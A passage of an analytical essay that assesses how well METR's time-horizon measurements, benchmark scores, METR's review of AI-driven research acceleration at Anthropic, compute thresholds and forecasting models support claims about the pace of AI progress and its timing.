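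By May 2026 the best AI systems were near the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that leading systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

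AI systems did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR had them design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The first of these is close to a direct test in Parker's sense, because METR's researchers are the people who would use such evaluations. Its result is stronger evidence about whether METR could hand this part of its work over to an AI system than a week-long horizon on checkable tasks, which is only indirect evidence. The result does not rule out narrower uses, such as writing the code for an evaluation that a researcher has designed herself, but those need their own test.

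### Equal steps that are not equal

METR draws its chart so that each doubling of the horizon takes up the same distance, which can lead people to treat equal ratios as equal gains. To examine whether they are, Nguyen and Fithian changed an assumption behind METR's curve. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Nguyen and Fithian allowed that amount to vary, and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

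The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch are about equally hard for AI systems, however long they take people. A small improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. Their model also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's curve did, by all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

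This casts more doubt on the horizon lengths in the chart than on the upward trend, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track a general skill at software tasks rather well, even where the number of minutes it gives for a system is wrong.

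Nguyen and Fithian make clear that this conclusion is conditional. The first three questions on their checklist for construct validity are whether the tasks represent real work, whether a single number can capture ability, and whether human time means the same thing across tasks and METR has measured it well. They assume that the answers are yes, and test only whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Critics of the time horizon mostly dispute the three assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that new, longer tasks need not continue the straight line, so another flat stretch could appear among tasks that take weeks.

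### The same questions, asked through a chatbot

Parker's problem space includes the methodology, which in AI testing includes even how the tester reaches the system. Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, an interface that lets a program send questions to an AI system, while most people type into a chatbot on a website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They sent identical questions by both routes within seconds of each other, repeated each question in five trials, turned off memory and personalization, and graded all the answers the same way.

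Scores through the API were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and repeated answers agreed more often in being right or wrong (96.9% of the time against 94.8%). Rankings differed more than these averages suggest. The rank correlation between the two routes, which would be 1 if the seven systems came in the same order by both, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge where the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a harder test of factual knowledge, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. So API scores are a good guide to how AI systems rank when the systems are far apart, but a very poor one when they are close together, which is when buyers most want help.

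On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%). A programmer building a product on the API and an office manager choosing a chatbot for her staff might both use the published API scores to find the less biased system. The programmer would choose correctly, but the manager would choose the system that scored worse in the chatbot.

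Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions that chatbots are thought to receive. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They also could not confirm that companies serve exactly the same AI by both routes, so some of the difference may lie in the AI itself. This possibility matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to explain the gap, but hardly at all to the manager, who would be misled either way. Like the data users Wallis worried about, she has no contact with the people who produced the score.

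### When a company's rules depend on the result

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) paraphrases the threshold as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

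In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

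METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (details in Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, though this range is a judgment, not a formal confidence interval. The main published measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, is a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AI systems from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

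This is good evidence about the direction of the change. Every estimate is above 1, and the interval for the main one lies well above 1. The claim that progress has at least doubled is much less secure, because 2 is well inside the interval. If we crudely treat the interval as a probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more.

METR's measurement also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy's threshold concerns capabilities overall, and METR's own November results show that the two can differ. The comparison period differs from the policy's too. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and METR understates the speed-up. The policy's condition about cause can also be read in two ways. If AI must double the pace by itself, the condition isn't met, because 80% of an extra 100% gives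 only 1.8 times the original pace. If automation need only be a plausible explanation of the doubling, METR's guess is enough.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts. The private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Measurements this uncertain can show that development is speeding up, but they cannot separate 1.97 from 2, so they could not support the public claim that the speed-up was below 2.

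Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is stronger than the 40% figure suggests, because the policy does not require proof. The words "expect" and "plausibly" suit a precautionary rule, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If a missed crossing were four times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act as though it had crossed the threshold once the probability exceeded 20%. On that basis Cotra seems right about what the rule requires, even though the published numbers do not establish that progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the systems Anthropic had in July were low, but similarly thought it plausible that those systems had crossed the company's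 early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR may therefore have better grounds for its conclusion than the index alone provides. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see it cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) proposes that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

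## Judging compute trends and forecasts of AI capabilities

People want different things from a forecast of AI progress. An economist may only want to know how fast AI systems improved over the past few years. A company planning its hiring wants to know when AI will reach a milestone, such as completing a month-long software project. A government deciding whether to draw up emergency plans may need to know only that the milestone could come soon. A regulator or an AI developer may want a numerical threshold that triggers a precaution.

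Different errors matter for each of these purposes. If every measurement is twice too high, the economist's rate is still right, but the company's date is wrong by one doubling time. The government can use a forecast that gets the most likely date wrong, as long as the early dates are consistent with the evidence. A trigger can go off too early without much harm if the precaution is a small burden, but it must not go off too late. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research, as Cotra reports. That is enough for anyone who has to get safeguards ready, even though it doesn't give a usable date.

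### A threshold for training compute

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use much more easily than what capabilities it will produce. Compute has also grown fairly steadily. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of leading AI systems grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months.

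The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses compute as a filter. A general-purpose AI system is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Developers may argue that their system does not belong in this group, and the European Commission may add systems below the threshold. As a filter, the threshold only has to pick out most of the systems that deserve a closer look. Some false alarms are acceptable because the closer look can correct them.

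The same number is weak evidence of what a given system can do, because better algorithms let developers get more out of each operation. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. At the central rate, a developer could match a system trained with 10^25 operations two years later with about 8 × 10^23, far below the threshold. To keep covering the same capabilities, the EU would have to lower the threshold every year, even as growth in compute pushes more systems over the existing one.

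How a developer spends the compute also matters. Meta trained the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest versions may have gained less from their extra compute than if they had also been trained on more text.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to time horizons if growth in compute slowed down. They assume that an AI system's horizon, Y, depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then

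growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth of a quantity that quadruples every year leaves it doubling every year.

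Whitfill and colleagues estimate the exponent γ at about 0.45. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the combined growth is 14-fold. The horizon then grows by a factor of 14^0.45, or about 3.3, each year, which means it doubles every seven months. If compute only doubles each year, algorithmic progress slows to a factor of about 1.9, and the horizon takes 14 months to double. The seven-month figure matches METR's long-run trend because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 from that trend, so the match is not evidence for the model.

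The forecast estimates OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and its future compute from the company's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas the simple trend predicts it in 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI systems are further from reaching them when the slowdown begins.

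Whitfill and colleagues could test the claim that γ is constant. They compared smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 and of the Chinese system Qwen 2.5, since the versions in each family use nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each group. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how the developers had spent the compute.

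This is only moderate support because the data cover just two model families, the researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks, and the points level off a little at the top. The data cannot rule out a slight bend, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for one by letting γ fall as compute rises, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Their other main assumption, which is harder to test and probably matters more, is that experimental compute, not researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster without more hardware. As a check, they added human researchers to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45%, close to the original 50%.

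That check does not cover AI systems doing the research. If the effective supply of research labour grew tenfold in a year, the same formula implies that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about 30%. Such an increase is no longer far-fetched. METR judged in November 2026 that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since AI has not sped up the growth of compute. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally to algorithms, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Her figures depend on rough assumptions, but if they are even nearly right, compute is no longer a good stand-in for everything that drives progress.

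Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and the model suits that purpose. It shows that a plausible slowdown in spending could delay milestones by years, provided that compute remains the bottleneck. The model is much less suited to predicting when those milestones will arrive. The slowdown scenario had AI systems reaching a one-week horizon later than the trend did, yet the best systems seem to have reached about that level by November 2026, before the slowdown was due to begin. Either compute grew faster than projected or the link between compute and horizon changed, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

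### Rates, levels and dates

METR's trend is a better guide to how fast time horizons grow than to how long they are. In ErnestScribbler's variations of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3. Just accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also doesn't build the exponential growth into its method, since, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates AI systems' horizons without using their release dates.

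The doubling time is less certain than the 10% suggests, because those variations concerned how to treat the human timings, and the choice of tasks matters more. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that shortened recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, which flattens the trend slightly.

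Errors that affect only the long tasks are the most worrying. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks and the short ones are right, it doubled 6.5 times, or once every 5.4 months. ErnestScribbler mentions a possible bias in the other direction, which only METR has the data to test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, its times for those tasks are too short, and progress has been faster than the trend indicates.

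To turn a rate into a date, a forecaster also needs a starting level:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the best AI systems now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the working week that Faisal reported from METR's November update. A working month of 167 hours is then 2.06 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 5.64. The table uses METR's two estimates of the doubling time since 2024 (89 and 109 days) and its long-run figure of about seven months. The last column shows how much either date changes if the starting level is wrong by a factor of 2.3.

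| Doubling time | To 167 hours | To 2,000 hours | Effect of a 2.3-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 6.0 months | 16.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.4 months | 20.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 7 months | 14.4 months | 39.5 months | 8.4 months |

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month in about July 2027 and a working year in August 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches them in early 2028 and early 2030. An error in the level matters for the working-month date because the 4.3-month shift it causes is more than half of the 7.4-month wait. For the working-year date, the choice of doubling time matters far more. A company planning for 2027 should therefore worry about how METR timed its tasks, while a company planning for 2030 should worry about whether the recent pace will last.

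Past data may not be enough to tell whether a trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's results. The curves fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Combining more benchmarks does not solve this problem either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, and found that the best systems had improved by about 0.55 units a year. They then converted capability into time horizons with a fitted formula:

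horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30. Because the formula is exponential, an error of only 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues also warn that their extrapolation ignores what drives the trend, so the interval does not account for changes in those causes.

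It is also unclear what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that people can rarely split an hour of debugging between them but almost always split a year-long software project into smaller tasks. If AI systems can do the same, a system that reliably completes two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and the horizon would rise sharply without much change in the underlying skill. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well requires understanding the whole, but she says it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. That possibility is a reason not to put much weight on the 2,000-hour dates in the table.

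### Looking back at the projection for 2030

Extended in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, METR's early trend reached a 167-hour time horizon in 2030. In January 2026, one of the method's main authors wrote in a METR note that this date and the trend's slope were the most important numbers to estimate, and thought the original paper had estimated both well.

The forecast date of early 2030 now looks too late. A trend that doubles every seven months and reaches 167 hours at the start of 2030 implies a horizon of about four hours in November 2026. If the best systems are already at 40 hours, their horizon is ten times longer than projected, which puts them almost two years ahead of the trend. Even if their horizon doubles only every seven months after that, it will reach 167 hours in early 2028.

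METR has changed its tasks since making the projection, so part of this lead may be due to the new suite. Kinniment and colleagues have also concluded that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the new tasks are unlikely to explain the whole lead. Even if the new figure were 2.3 times too high, the true horizon would be about 17 hours, four times the projected level. The best systems were also probably ahead of the projection before METR changed its tasks. On the original tasks, which allow a fairer comparison, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, when the projection implied about an hour and a quarter. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, was above that.

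The trend was adequate for describing the pace from 2019 to 2025 but probably not for dating the milestone to within a year. How much this matters depends on the user. The projection supported the conclusion that month-long tasks were possible by 2030, but anyone who relied on it to put off preparing until 2029 would have been badly misled.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for a change of pace. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, and gave 40 as her 80th percentile. Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours. In March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. A 40-hour horizon in November would match her January 80th percentile but fall well below her March guess,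 though METR's newer tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind.

The trend may be a much worse guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that their AI systems complete 80% of the time. Naam also derived horizons for the same systems from Epoch AI's capability index, which grew out of Ho and colleagues' work. These were 33 times as long as the horizons based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI would reach milestones on real work about 18 months later than on METR's tasks with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, and almost three years later with horizons doubling every seven months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations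 of METR's chart predict, so the growth rate may differ as well.

Some of this gap may come from how the comparison is made. One objection to Naam is that some of the tasks employees give to AI are impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI system could succeed 80% of the time. Newsroom America reports that people also disagree about what OpenAI's data show. Still, a manager who wants to know when she can hand over her own projects to AI should prefer even rough data on real projects to a precise trend on self-contained ones.

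### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans at almost everything. The group's timelines model forecasts when the first "Automated Coder", an AI system that could do all the coding at a leading AI company, will arrive. METR's January note reports that changing a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move this date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on that parameter.

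An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on one number. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r = 1, growth is exponential and the milestone is 40 months away. If r = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the milestone is 26 months away. If r = 1.1, it is 64 months away. After three doublings, though, the fast and slow cases are only 2.4 months apart. At four months per doubling, that gap corresponds to about a 50% difference in the horizon, which is within METR's error bars, historically a factor of two in each direction. Telling the cases apart might take several more years of data, and in the fast case the milestone would already have been reached by then.

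*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess about what would happen, so it is fair to judge it on its dates as well as on what it shows to be possible. In November 2026 Naam wrote that recent updates from the project's leaders still projected a singularity fairly soon. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but Naam calculates that the scenario implies task horizons over 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz's comparison is about how fast research is speeding up, while Naam's is about how long a piece of ordinary work AI can do reliably. A model with r slightly above 1 could also have produced a fast 2026, so an early success is only weak evidence that the early dates are right.

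The model therefore seems better at showing what is possible than at predicting when it will happen. If values of r that lead to an Automated Coder in 2028 fit the evidence about as well as values that lead to one in 2050, then arrival in 2028 is at least a candidate for what Katzav calls a real possibility, unless there is good reason to think it could not happen. Naam's data are the best such reason available, but they come from two companies over a few months, and METR's findings at Anthropic point the other way.

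That is enough for a government deciding whether to prepare a plan, because preparing one is a small burden compared with being caught without it. A decision that depends on the odds, such as whether to halt a large research programme at great expense, requires more. A forecaster can always give odds by choosing a probability distribution for r, but with so little data, the odds will mostly reflect that choice.
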